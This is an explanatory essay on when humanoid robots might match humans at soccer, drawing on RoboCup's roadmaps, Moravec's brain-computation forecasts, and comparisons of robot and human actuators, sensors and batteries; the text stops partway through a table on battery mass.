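# When robots will match humans at soccer and other physical skills, and what that would show about modelling humans

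## The 2050 soccer goal and what would count as reaching it

RoboCup is an annual international robotics competition, best known for its robot soccer tournaments. Its organisers want a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the most recent World Cup winners by the middle of the 21st century, under the official rules of FIFA, soccer's governing body. RoboCup's *Objective* compares this goal with the Apollo programme, because a soccer robot would be worth little in itself and most of the value would lie in what engineers had to invent to build it. The goal is also a useful test case for the wider question of how soon machines will see and move as well as people do.

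In July 2025 RoboCup (2025) announced that it would combine its soccer leagues, some of which used wheeled or simulated players, into one effort built around humanoid robots (robots with two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions). Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee, said in AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that the 2050 goal remained and only the path to it would change. Rossi had also played in a match in which people beat the winning humanoid team of 2025.

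### Where the goal came from

Plans for robot soccer began before IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, though the story is usually told as starting with that match. According to RoboCup's own history, the Canadian computer scientist Alan Mackworth put the idea of soccer-playing robots into print in 1992, and a workshop in Tokyo that October discussed soccer as a grand challenge for AI. In June 1993 a group including Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano decided to launch a "Robot J-League", named after Japan's new professional league, and they announced the project that September. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue almost four years later, in May 1997. The first robot soccer tournament took place a little more than three months after that, with 40 teams in Nagoya, Japan, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

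Chess still gave the founders a pattern to copy. *RoboCup*, the paper by Kitano, Asada and colleagues that introduced the project, describes chess as a "standard problem", a shared task on which researchers could compare methods, with ratings that measured each program's improvement. By 1997 chess had little left to offer as a standard problem, and the founders wanted another.

Their goal, slightly different from today's, was to beat Brazil's World Cup team, and they expected this to take "decades of efforts, if not centuries". *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues, 2015) cites a later paper, by Kitano and Asada (2000), for the present wording. Many accounts date the 2050 pledge to 1997, but the deadline may have been set a little after the project began.

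The case for roughly fifty years rests on analogy. RoboCup's *Objective* page says that fifty years passed between the first digital computers and Deep Blue, and also between the Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing, though the second gap was actually 66 years (1903 to 1969). These examples show that half a century can be enough to achieve something that once looked absurd, but they give no reason to think that soccer is about as hard as either.

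Soccer appealed to the founders because it poses problems that chess does not. A chess position stays still while the computer thinks, and both players can see the whole board. In soccer, the ball keeps rolling, and each player sees only part of the pitch and has to guess at the rest. A robot has to work out what is happening from an image, while a chess program receives a list of pieces and squares. A soccer team also consists of eleven separate decision-makers who have to cooperate with little time to talk, whereas one program moves all sixteen chess pieces.

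A soccer robot must also control a body. In Robohub's *Why football, not chess, is the true final frontier* (2016), Daniel Polani, a computer scientist who works on robot soccer, lists difficulties such as kicking while running, spotting a ball against a glaring sun, running on wet grass, and carrying enough energy for 45 minutes. Deep Blue could play chess without solving any of these problems. Manuela Veloso, one of RoboCup's founders, says in Nautilus' *The Unexpected Humanity of Robot Soccer* that it would be very hard even to build a robot that could pick up any chess piece, on any board, in any light, without ever dropping it.

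### The four conditions

The goal contains four conditions, and each is looser than it sounds.

Autonomy means that the robots act on their own sensing and computation. At the first humanoid competition, in 2002, many robots needed a remote control or a tether because they could not carry enough computing and battery power, and Gerndt and colleagues report that the robots did not all act autonomously until 2004. The condition does not specify how far eleven robots may act as one machine. If a single program ran all of them over a radio link, no person would be steering, but the team would have one controller for all its players, which no human team can have.

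RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* defines human form for the current league. A robot must have a torso, a head, two arms and two legs. Its legs must make up 35% to 70% of its height, and its arm span must be 80% to 120% of its height. It must walk, run or jump on its feet without leaning on its arms. Its sensors must roughly match human senses, so cameras with less than a 180-degree view, microphones, and sensors for balance and touch are allowed, while laser rangefinders, all-round cameras and compasses are banned. Its body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) must be between 5 and 30, though 5 is far below what a person could survive. None of these requirements limits how fast a robot may run or how hard it may kick.

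FIFA wrote the official rules for people, so they don't limit players' size, shape or "actuators" (the motors and other devices that move a robot's joints) either. In *The human in the loop*, Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot the size and shape of a goal, parked in the goal, and another that fires the ball into the corner from a cannon. These robots would impress nobody. Chess and Go, the board game at which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, never raised this problem, because a win counted however the computer chose its moves. Itsuki Noda, who built RoboCup's first soccer simulator, told Vice that a powerful kicking machine and a "super-goalie" would not be so hard to make. For Noda, the hard part is making a robot that never injures people and can read their intentions and show its own.

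A fair match needs rules that nobody has settled yet. Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010), in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, proposed some, which Rossi and colleagues take up. No robot should be too fast, too strong or too precise to count as human-like. Teammates should differ somewhat in their abilities and communicate only through sounds that people can hear. A robot coach should work under much the same limits as a human one. The difficulty of the 2050 goal depends a good deal on these limits.

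The World Cup winners would have to agree to play, and they would want to know that it was safe. Rossi and colleagues work through a collision with one of RoboCup's wheeled robots, which weigh up to 40 kilograms and reach 4 metres per second. At those limits, the robot's momentum is 160 kilogram-metres per second. If it stops against a person within a hundredth of a second, the average force is 16,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a large car. Padding lowers the force by making the collision last longer. A robot could also see the person and slow down, but always giving way would put it at a disadvantage in tackles.

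One match is also a noisy test of which team is better. Argentina won the 2022 World Cup despite losing to Saudi Arabia, a weaker team. A single robot victory would meet the goal as worded without showing that the robots were the better team.

### What "human-level" can mean

People often describe the goal as robots reaching "human-level" soccer, but the term is ambiguous without a stated comparison group, such as beginners, typical adults, professionals or champions. It also needs a stated task, since a robot might take penalties as well as a professional but do everything else badly.

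A series of milestones is useful, and most of them come from RoboCup's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014), whose planned dates were aspirations from the start.

| Milestone | Nearest step in the 2014 roadmap |
|---|---|
| One skill | Outrun the president of RoboCup (2030); outrun an Olympic champion (2040) |
| Short game under altered rules | Six a side, 30-metre pitch, 25-minute halves (2025) |
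| Match against amateurs | Eight a side, 50-metre pitch, 30-minute halves, against an "unprofessional human team" (2030) |
| Match against professionals | No exact equivalent; junior champion teams, eight a side, 70-metre pitch, 35-minute halves (2035) |
| Match against champions | Full FIFA rules against human teams from 2040; the world champions by 2050 |

Even the planned game against amateurs is scaled down. A full match, with eleven players a side for 90 minutes on grass, is a separate milestone against any opponent, because it tests batteries and durability as much as skill.

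The steps toward the 2050 goal are probably not evenly spaced, and chess gives some idea of how misleading early progress can be. In 1968 the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Donald Michie bet David Levy, then Scotland's chess champion, that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won, and Deep Blue beat the world champion 29 years after the bet. The Register's *Robot footballers 'will beat Human Race first eleven by 2050'* quotes Claude Sammut, a computer scientist and RoboCup team leader, who compares that bet to the soccer goal.

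RoboCup's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022), a draft meant to replace the 2014 plan, proposes changing the rules when robots pass measured thresholds instead of on fixed dates. It notes the criticism that research advances through breakthroughs and cannot follow a schedule. The measures include the greatest distance a robot covers in five seconds, the time it takes to cover the last metre before a kick, and how often it kicks a ball that is rolling or in the air.

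Current competition is on the second rung. Under RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026), a team could field up to seven robots if they were under 110 centimetres tall, or up to five in the largest class. The biggest goals in RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) are 3 by 2 metres, compared with 7.32 by 2.44 metres in official human soccer.

### How a robot learns to play

Perception means using cameras and other sensors to work out where things are and how they move. On a full-size pitch, a robot may have to find a ball 100 metres away, which is a speck in a camera image. Rossi and colleagues explain that most RoboCup robots judge the ball's distance from its place in the image by assuming that it lies on the same flat ground they are standing on. This fails when the ball is in the air. Two cameras can measure depth by comparing their views, but inside one robot's head they sit so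 close together that distant objects look almost the same to both.

Motor control means choosing the forces at the joints, from moment to moment, so that the body moves as intended. For years most humanoid teams relied on the "zero moment point", roughly the spot on the ground where the forces that would tip the robot over cancel out. The robot will not topple as long as that spot stays under its feet. This method works for careful walking on flat ground but not for running, where no foot touches the ground for part of every stride. Soccer players also get shoved, and a robot that is shoved has to put a foot out quickly in the right place, which roboticists call a capture step.

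Engineers can write such controllers by hand or have the robot learn them. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions and receives a score for good outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions leading to a higher total score over time become more likely. Kitano and colleagues describe an early case from Asada's laboratory in Osaka. A robot learning to shoot at a goal missed, backed away to find a better position, which nobody had programmed it to do, and then scored. Adding a goalkeeper made the problem much harder because it enormously increased the number of possible situations, and the researchers had to train shooting and avoiding the keeper separately before combining them.

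Trial and error is slow, and it is expensive when a robot breaks in a fall. Researchers therefore do most of it in simulation, where a robot can fall a million times without damage, and then run the result on real hardware. This step, called simulation-to-reality transfer, often goes wrong. Typical causes are small differences in friction, lighting or the response of a joint, which can make a carefully trained robot fall (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). A common remedy is to vary those quantities at random during training, so that the real world looks like one more variation.

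In learning from demonstration, a person might steer the robot remotely through a hundred recorded passes, and a program then learns to produce the action that the person chose in each situation. The robot has no example to copy in situations missing from the recordings, and small errors can lead it into them. A robot trained this way still counts as autonomous if nobody is steering it during the match.

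### Three senses of modelling a human

A robot that plays soccer is in some sense a model of a human player, but "modelling a human" can mean three different things.

Matching humans at soccer can mean matching their performance, which is getting results as good as a person's by any method. A robot that scores penalties as often as a professional striker has done this, even if it launches the ball with a spring.

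Modelling humans can mean reproducing how the human brain or body works. A model of a goalkeeper's dive, in this sense, would pass through the same stages as the keeper's eyes, nerves and muscles, with the same delays, and would make the same mistakes. Removing one of the model's visual inputs should make it worse in the same way that covering one eye makes the keeper worse.

It can also mean predicting what a particular person, or people in general, will do next, for example which corner a striker will choose for a penalty. Rossi and colleagues would like robots to pick up subtler signs during play, such as the deep breath a player takes before a sprint or the small involuntary noise a player makes when free to receive the ball.

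## Forecasts from brain size, evolution and computing power

RoboCup's founders based their estimate of roughly fifty years on analogies with computers and aircraft. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, instead estimated how much computing the human brain does and when a machine that powerful would be cheap enough to put in a robot. The dates he gave, from his 1988 book *Mind Children* onwards, range from the late 2020s to the early 2050s, so RoboCup's 2050 goal is near the late end.

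### Why seeing and moving might be harder than chess

Moravec spent the 1970s at Stanford trying to make a robot see. Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that his computer needed seconds just to access every point of one camera image, and hours to match the views from two cameras. His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the two AI pioneers who lost the chess bet to David Levy, thought existing computers were fast enough. Moravec (2004) wrote in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, worth about two Newtons and three Einsteins.

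Reasoning programs seemed to support McCarthy's view. By the early 1970s they performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, attributed the difference to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on how well they saw and moved, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is poorly organised for it. People are bad at chess and superb at catching a ball, which is why chess feels harder.

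This is the source of Moravec's paradox, the claim that computers can easily do reasoning that people find hard, but have difficulty seeing and moving. Moravec estimated in 1991 that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. His 1998 essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* compares human abilities to a landscape that computer power is slowly flooding. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, and chess and theorem proving are in the foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century.

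### From the retina to the whole brain

To put a number on the brain, Moravec needed a piece of it that people understood well and that engineers had already imitated. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides sensing light, it detects edges and motion at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. The rest is multiplication, with computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second):

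- Retina: 1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- Brain: about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The figure had grown from his first guess of one trillion in the early 1970s. *Mind Children* gave 10 trillion, because he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

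Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second comes to 1,000 per neuron for a brain with 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that match the performance of groups of about a thousand neurons, and reproducing how the neurons work would take far more computing power.

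The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain. He assumed that neurons throughout the brain do about as much computing as those in the visual system, but nobody knew whether they do. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually regular, highly optimised and necessarily flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also tried counting signals between small columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Scaling by neuron numbers gives only 1 million to 10 million MIPS. Moravec replied that the retina might be more or less dense in computation than the rest of the brain, so his figure could be too low or too high.

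Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. The chess machine examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one third would have sounded just as plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power to win.

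These estimates span a factor of 10,000, but the forecast is still useful because computing power per dollar has grown exponentially. It doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. A 10,000-fold increase takes about 13 years at one doubling a year, or about 27 years at one doubling every two years.

Moravec's hardware forecast has done well. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) before 2030. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) separately estimates the brain's computing power from the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, and how often they fire. Its estimate is between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations per second, which is around the raw power of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Moravec's figure is at the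 bottom of that range. An H100 costs far more than the $1,000 he had in mind for a robot's brain, but the computing power exists. In 2026 Moravec told a journalist that his 1988 forecast, which pointed to human-level AI in 2028, was more or less on track, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026).

### Does computing power set the pace?

A forecast of when computers will be powerful enough predicts when robots will match humans only if computing power is what holds robots back. Moravec's evidence that it does came from thirty years of robot vision. One MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to get a rough three-dimensional sense of a room. From 1960 to 1990 the computers that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS, because research budgets shrank as fast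 as computer prices, and in his account the field made little progress. When computing power rose in the 1990s, programs began to read text and robots began to drive across country.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that this evidence came from a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those fields obviously needed a lot of computing. They worked instead on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, so there was no reason to expect progress to track computer speed.

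Moravec partly conceded the point. He answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. In his toy model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. If the same money went to ten researchers with supercomputers, they would have the necessary computing power by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. On this view, computing power was the bottleneck in 1998 because trial and error was keeping up with the hardware.

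### The robot timetable

Moravec matched each stage of robot development to an animal by brain size, and gave each stage about a decade. The dates below come from Moravec's *The Universal Robot*, *Rise of the Robots* (1999) together with the 1998 preface, and *Robots, After All* (2003).

| Generation | Power needed (1999 figures) | Date given in 1991 | Date given in 1998–99 | Date given in 2003 |
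|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like: does simple chores by fixed programs | 5,000 MIPS | 2000–2010 | 2010 | 2020 |
| Mouse-like: adapts through reward and punishment | 100,000 MIPS | 2010–2020 | 2020 | about 2033 |
| Monkey-like: rehearses tasks in a simulated world | 5 million MIPS | 2020–2030 | 2030 | about 2043 |
| Human-like: reasons and generalises | 100 million MIPS | 2030–2040 | 2040 | about 2053 |

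Over the twelve years between the first forecast and the last, the predicted date for the lizard-like robot moved about ten years later and the date for the human-like one about thirteen years later, so both remained about as far off as before.

Some of Moravec's detailed predictions were accurate. He expected small robot vacuum cleaners that map a home by 2005 or 2010, and these are now common. The Roomba, the first popular robot vacuum, came earlier but made no map. In 1991 he described a robot that would practise cooking in simulation, hitting its simulated elbow on a simulated cabinet until it learned to use the other arm. This is close to the simulation-to-reality transfer that engineers use today. He also foresaw that large computers would do the training and that many cheaper robots would run copies of the result.

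The lizard-like robot was Moravec's worst forecast. He expected it to dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, using 5,000 MIPS in the 1999 version of the forecast and 10,000 in the 2003 version. Ordinary personal computers passed both figures in the 2000s, but no general household robot followed. Either the animal comparison set the requirement much too low, or computing power was not what such a robot lacked. Both explanations count against Moravec, and this failure matters more than his correct hardware forecast because it tests the link between computing power and what robots can do.

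Moravec also estimated a date by treating evolutionary time as a rough measure of engineering difficulty. Brains like a guppy's appeared perhaps 200 million years after the first animals with nervous systems. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, so the remaining 350 million years of our ancestry should take about 35, which gives 2038. His 1998 preface gives 300 million years from our insect-like ancestors to something lizard-like, then 150 million to a mouse, 70 million to a monkey and 50 million to a human. At the same ten-million-fold speed-up from 1998, the lizard-like robot would arrive in about 2028 and the human-like one in about 2055. Moravec suspected that his schedule of equal ten-year steps was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

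In his encyclopaedia article *Robotics*, Moravec (2003) rated the winning teams at RoboCup, the robot soccer competition, at about the level of large insects or guppies. He compared the competition to computer chess between the 1960s, when amateurs could beat the best machines, and the 1990s. He added that a robot team able to beat people would still lack the skills for broader work.

### Ranking tasks by evolution and data

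Erdil, then at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, thought Moravec's explanation captured something important but left out a lot. Basic communication is very old, for example, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do, so a skill's age cannot be the full explanation.

Erdil's version starts with the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Recording the brain's 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take about 100 terabytes, so genes cannot specify the strength of each connection. They can specify the brain's general layout, its learning rules and a few instincts, and a person has to learn the rest during life. So natural selection did something like designing a learning system, and childhood corresponds to training it.

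A person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so at Erdil's figures for the brain, that training run takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 were trained with at least as much computing and far more data. If their learning methods had been as good as the brain's, they would have been better than people at everything. They were not, so the brain must learn some things much more efficiently.

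Erdil expects AI to be slow to match humans at skills that natural selection had both a long time and strong reason to improve, such as seeing and moving. Communication is old, but being good at it helps little when nobody else in the species is, so selection for it was weak until human culture took off. Abstract reasoning became useful too recently for selection to have improved it much. AI should also take over a task earlier if it can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Erdil therefore expects AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, followed by software engineering, digital art and the parts of management that people can do remotely. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come late.

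Erdil also suggests that a small gap between the median person and the best, given equal practice, is a sign that a task will be hard for AI. People differ little where natural selection has pushed everyone close to a limit. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, for example, whereas some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others. In soccer, this would make free kicks and tactics easier for robots, because players differ a lot in them. Skills that almost any child on the pitch has, such as seeing where the ball is going and staying upright after a shove, would be harder.

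Erdil calls the theory speculative. One gap in it is that a skill may be old and valuable but still easy to engineer, if selection found a good solution early and then had nothing left to improve. Erdil mentions this possibility but argues against it only by pointing to AI's poor performance at some old skills, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

### Did anyone ever test the paradox?

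The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he points out that nobody has tested it. A proper test would involve rating how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then checking whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI.

Among the tasks that interest people in AI, difficulty for humans and difficulty for machines will appear inversely related even if they have nothing to do with each other. Programmers routinely handle thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, without remark. Serious researchers mostly avoid the many tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. The remaining tasks are either easy for people and hard for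 machines, like soccer, which make good research problems, or hard for people and easy for machines, like searching the web, which make good products.

This objection weakens the popular form of the paradox more than Erdil's, since Erdil claims only that human difficulty is a poor guide to AI difficulty and then offers other guides. Narayanan's remaining objection, that reasoning may not be a separate, recent layer on top of perception and common sense, applies to both. The reasoning programs Moravec admired in the 1970s worked in small closed worlds, such as stacking blocks, and failed outside them. On this view, their success showed that closed problems are easy, whatever skill they require.

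Narayanan proposes that the lack of a way to check answers often limits AI reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once whether it won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate, accurate judgment of each.

### Vision and mathematics as tests

Object recognition used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, suddenly made machines much better at it. Narayanan thinks this shows how little the paradox could predict. Someone relying on it in 2011 would have expected vision to stay hard, and people who now rely on it to dismiss robotics could be wrong in the same way.

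The same episode supports Moravec's calculation fairly well. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, and the change came when they began to run it on graphics chips. Progress in computer vision had depended on computing power, much as he said. It had also depended on data, since the networks of 2012 learned from more than a million labelled photographs.

Vision is a problem for Erdil's ranking. Sight is hundreds of millions of years older than language, yet machines learned to recognise objects about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. Erdil could answer that labelling photographs is a small part of seeing, or that the internet supplied an enormous number of pictures. The second answer seems right, but it means that data mattered more than the skill's age.

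In December 2024 Erdil put the abstract parts of mathematics and research among the first things AI would automate, and progress in mathematics has since fitted that forecast. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Digi24's *Vor avea un impact economic uluitor*, which summarises an article in The Economist, contrasts that proof with robots that still struggle to fold a sheet. Narayanan had written in January that AI able to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was still very much unsolved. For mathematics, that judgement was soon out of date. But checking is unusually reliable in mathematics, because a computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so the result fits Narayanan's explanation about as well as Erdil's.

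Running is one of the oldest skills animals have, so if evolutionary age determined difficulty, it should be among the last skills at which robots match humans. But it is also easy to practise in simulation, because a simulator can immediately measure whether the robot fell over and how far it got. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in 2026, faster than the human world record, when the best time at the previous year's event had been over 20 seconds. Skilled hands evolved much more recently than running, yet robots are further behind on them. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* (2026), calls robots very good at locomotion and acrobatics but nowhere near people in dexterity. Easy practice with quick feedback seems to predict robots'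 progress better than evolutionary age does, though a handful of cases can't settle the question, and running fast in a straight line is only one part of moving well.

### The missing step

Moravec said in 1999 that he would be proved wrong if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain and some human skill still eluded them. Brains would then have an ability that computers lack, and scientists would have to find it. Robots are now close to meeting that condition, and folding a sheet is the skill that still eludes them. Scientists have more ordinary explanations to try first, because a robot also needs a body that can do the job, a learning algorithm, and experience to learn from.

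Moravec thought bodies were not the obstacle, since industrial arms could already do manual work. That was too optimistic given the limits of motors, batteries and hands, especially for a full soccer match. For many tasks, a person can test the body by steering the robot. If the robot succeeds with an operator but fails without one, its body is good enough for that task. When Tesla's humanoids served drinks at an event in October 2024, people were apparently controlling them remotely. According to Understanding AI, the robots' hardware was capable of tending bar, but their software was not.

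With current algorithms, robots mostly lack training data. Engineers can generate almost unlimited running practice in a simulator, but handling cloth or a slippery cup is harder to simulate, touch data for hands is scarce, and no collection of recorded movement compares with the text used to train chatbots. Current algorithms are also part of the problem, because a child learns to pick up a cup from far less experience than a robot, and a method that learned as efficiently would not need so much data. Robots could therefore catch up through more data or better learning.

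Neither has a growth trend as steady as the one Moravec had for computer power, so his method gives a date for the hardware but only a guess for the robot. Soccer involves both physics and people. A robot can learn to run, balance and strike a ball in a simulator because the physics is fairly well understood. It can learn to beat eleven professionals there only if the simulated opponents feint, press and tackle as professionals do, and building those opponents requires predicting people.

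## How robot bodies compare with human bodies

A soccer robot needs a body that can run, turn, kick and withstand shoves for ninety minutes. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compared animals and robots at running. At the time, animals were ahead in range (how far they can go), agility (speed, jumping and turning) and robustness (how well they keep going on rough ground or with an injury). To see whether animals win because their parts are better, the paper compared five subsystems of a runner: power, frame, actuation, sensing and control. With few exceptions, the engineered parts were as good as the biological ones or better.

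### Muscles, motors and heat

Muscles and motors have to supply torque (turning force at a joint) and power (the rate of doing work). Runners carry their own muscles or motors, so torque and power per kilogram matter. The figures below come from Burden and colleagues and from *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025), which compares human and robotic hands.

| | Muscle | Electric motor | Hydraulic actuator |
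|---|---|---|---|
| Power per kilogram | About 500 W | 100 W in the hand comparison; at least ten times muscle for the best motors in Burden and colleagues | About 2,000 W |
| Torque per kilogram | 2 to 5 times that of a motor without gears | Equal to muscle or better, with high-ratio gears and springs | Can exceed both |
| Share of energy turned into motion | About 30% | Over 90% at best | Often much lower than either |

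The two power figures for motors appear to conflict because they rest on different measures. Burden and colleagues averaged power over a whole stride. The figure of 500 watts per kilogram for muscle must be a brief peak, because 20 kilograms of leg muscle would produce 10 kilowatts at that rate, several times what any sprinter produces. The stride average is the better guide for a running leg, and it favours motors.

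Muscle's advantage in torque disappears once the motor has gears, but gears also increase the motor's apparent inertia. Sunbeam (2025), in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, explains that torque rises in proportion to the gear ratio, while apparent inertia rises with its square. A 10:1 gearbox gives ten times the torque, but makes the spinning part of the motor resist a push on the limb as if it were a hundred times heavier. The leg becomes strong but slow to yield when the foot lands or the leg hits another player's shin. Burden and colleagues note that a spring between the gearbox and the limb restores much of the ability to yield.

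Sunbeam also warns against judging a joint by its peak torque. A robot joint might match human torque when still and human speed when unloaded, but not both at once. In walking, the human ankle does most of its work while turning at 8 to 12 radians per second (roughly 460 to 690 degrees per second), so a fair test measures the robot ankle's torque at those speeds and at the same angles.

Hydraulic actuators, which push fluid through cylinders, are the most powerful for their weight, but they need a heavy fluid system alongside the robot's wiring and waste a lot of energy.

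Heat limits how long a motor can work hard. Torque requires current, and the heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. Soccer suits motors fairly well in this respect, since players sprint for a few seconds and then jog. In tests of a new humanoid arm described in *RAIPAL* (2026), engineers ran a constant current through each joint at 20 °C and calculated that the arm could hold loads for longer than a human arm over most of the range they examined. Legs carry the whole body, though, and some World Cup matches are played in much hotter weather.

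At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a humanoid made a standing high jump of 2.88 metres, well above the human record, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). *Can robots play football?* (Francis, 2025) reports that Dou Jing, the games' organiser, said in June 2025 that current actuators could not reproduce human motion and that robots might need entirely new ones. The jump makes that view look too pessimistic about raw strength.

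### Bones, tendons and skin

The skeleton is the easiest part to match. Weight for weight, carbon fibre is three to five times as stiff as bone and about ten times as strong, according to Burden and colleagues. Carbon fibre does not heal as bone does, but a team can replace a broken strut before the next match.

Tendons are harder to do without because they stretch as the foot lands and return part of the energy as it leaves the ground. Engineered rubber and Kevlar can store at least as much energy per kilogram as tendon, but many humanoids have stiff joints. At every step, their motors must replace the energy that tendons would have saved.

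*Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) compares human muscles with a robot's actuators in simulations of the same movements, based on recordings of 20 people. The muscles were 3.3 times as efficient, and the gap was widest in movements like jumping and squatting, where tendons help most. The simulations left out contact forces, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but the result shows how a robot can waste energy even though a good motor is about three times as efficient as muscle.

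Robots also divide work among their joints differently from humans. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, studied the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. When people walk, their ankles supply 40% to 50% of the work that pushes the body along. In simulation, the G1's ankles supplied about 5%, and about 11% after the researchers rewarded the robot for matching recorded human movement. Most of the rest came from its hips.

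Springs can make a kick faster as well as saving energy. Haddadin, Laue and colleagues (2009), in *Kick it with Elasticity*, used a standard formula for the collision between foot and ball:

ball speed = foot speed × m(1 + e) / (m + M)

Here m is the effective mass of the foot and leg, M is the mass of the ball (0.45 kilograms), and e, about 0.5, describes how bouncy the impact is. With an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the ball leaves at 1.35 times the speed of the foot, so a 28 m/s shot needs a foot moving at about 21 m/s. A player's knee turns at up to 1,375 degrees per second in such a kick, while the robot arm the researchers used in place of a leg reached 130 degrees per second. A motor can slowly store energy in a spring, which can then release it faster than the motor could supply it directly.

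Humanoid robots kick much harder than they used to. The humanoid that won its RoboCup league in 2007 kicked a light ball at about 2 m/s. Xinhua reports that the Booster T2, a soccer humanoid introduced in 2026, kicks at over 100 km/h (about 28 m/s), which is as hard as a professional's shot.

Touch is the sense in which people most clearly surpass robots. Cameras have about as many pixels as the eye has light receptors, and engineered strain sensors can detect much smaller forces than skin can. But Burden and colleagues count roughly 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors in a human body. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid to sprint using only the positions and speeds of its 17 joints and a motion sensor in its torso. Those sensors were enough for running on a track, but a soccer player who shields the ball with a defender leaning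 on their back uses touch all over the body. A robot with so few sensors would have to infer the contact from its joints.

### Batteries against body fat

The energy a robot needs for a match depends on its cost of transport, which is the energy it uses divided by the product of its weight and the distance it covers. A 70-kilogram robot weighs about 687 newtons. Over 10.5 kilometres, a typical distance for an outfield player, its weight times distance is 7.2 million joules, or 2 kilowatt-hours. The robot therefore needs 2 kilowatt-hours multiplied by its cost of transport.

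The battery masses below are based on an assumed 200 watt-hours per kilogram, about what a good lithium-ion pack stores. The figure for Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot of the 2000s, comes from *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012).

| Cost of transport | Basis | Energy for 10.5 km | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Unitree G1 walking, joint work only (Choi and colleagues) | 0.8 to 1.2 kWh | 4 to 6 kg |
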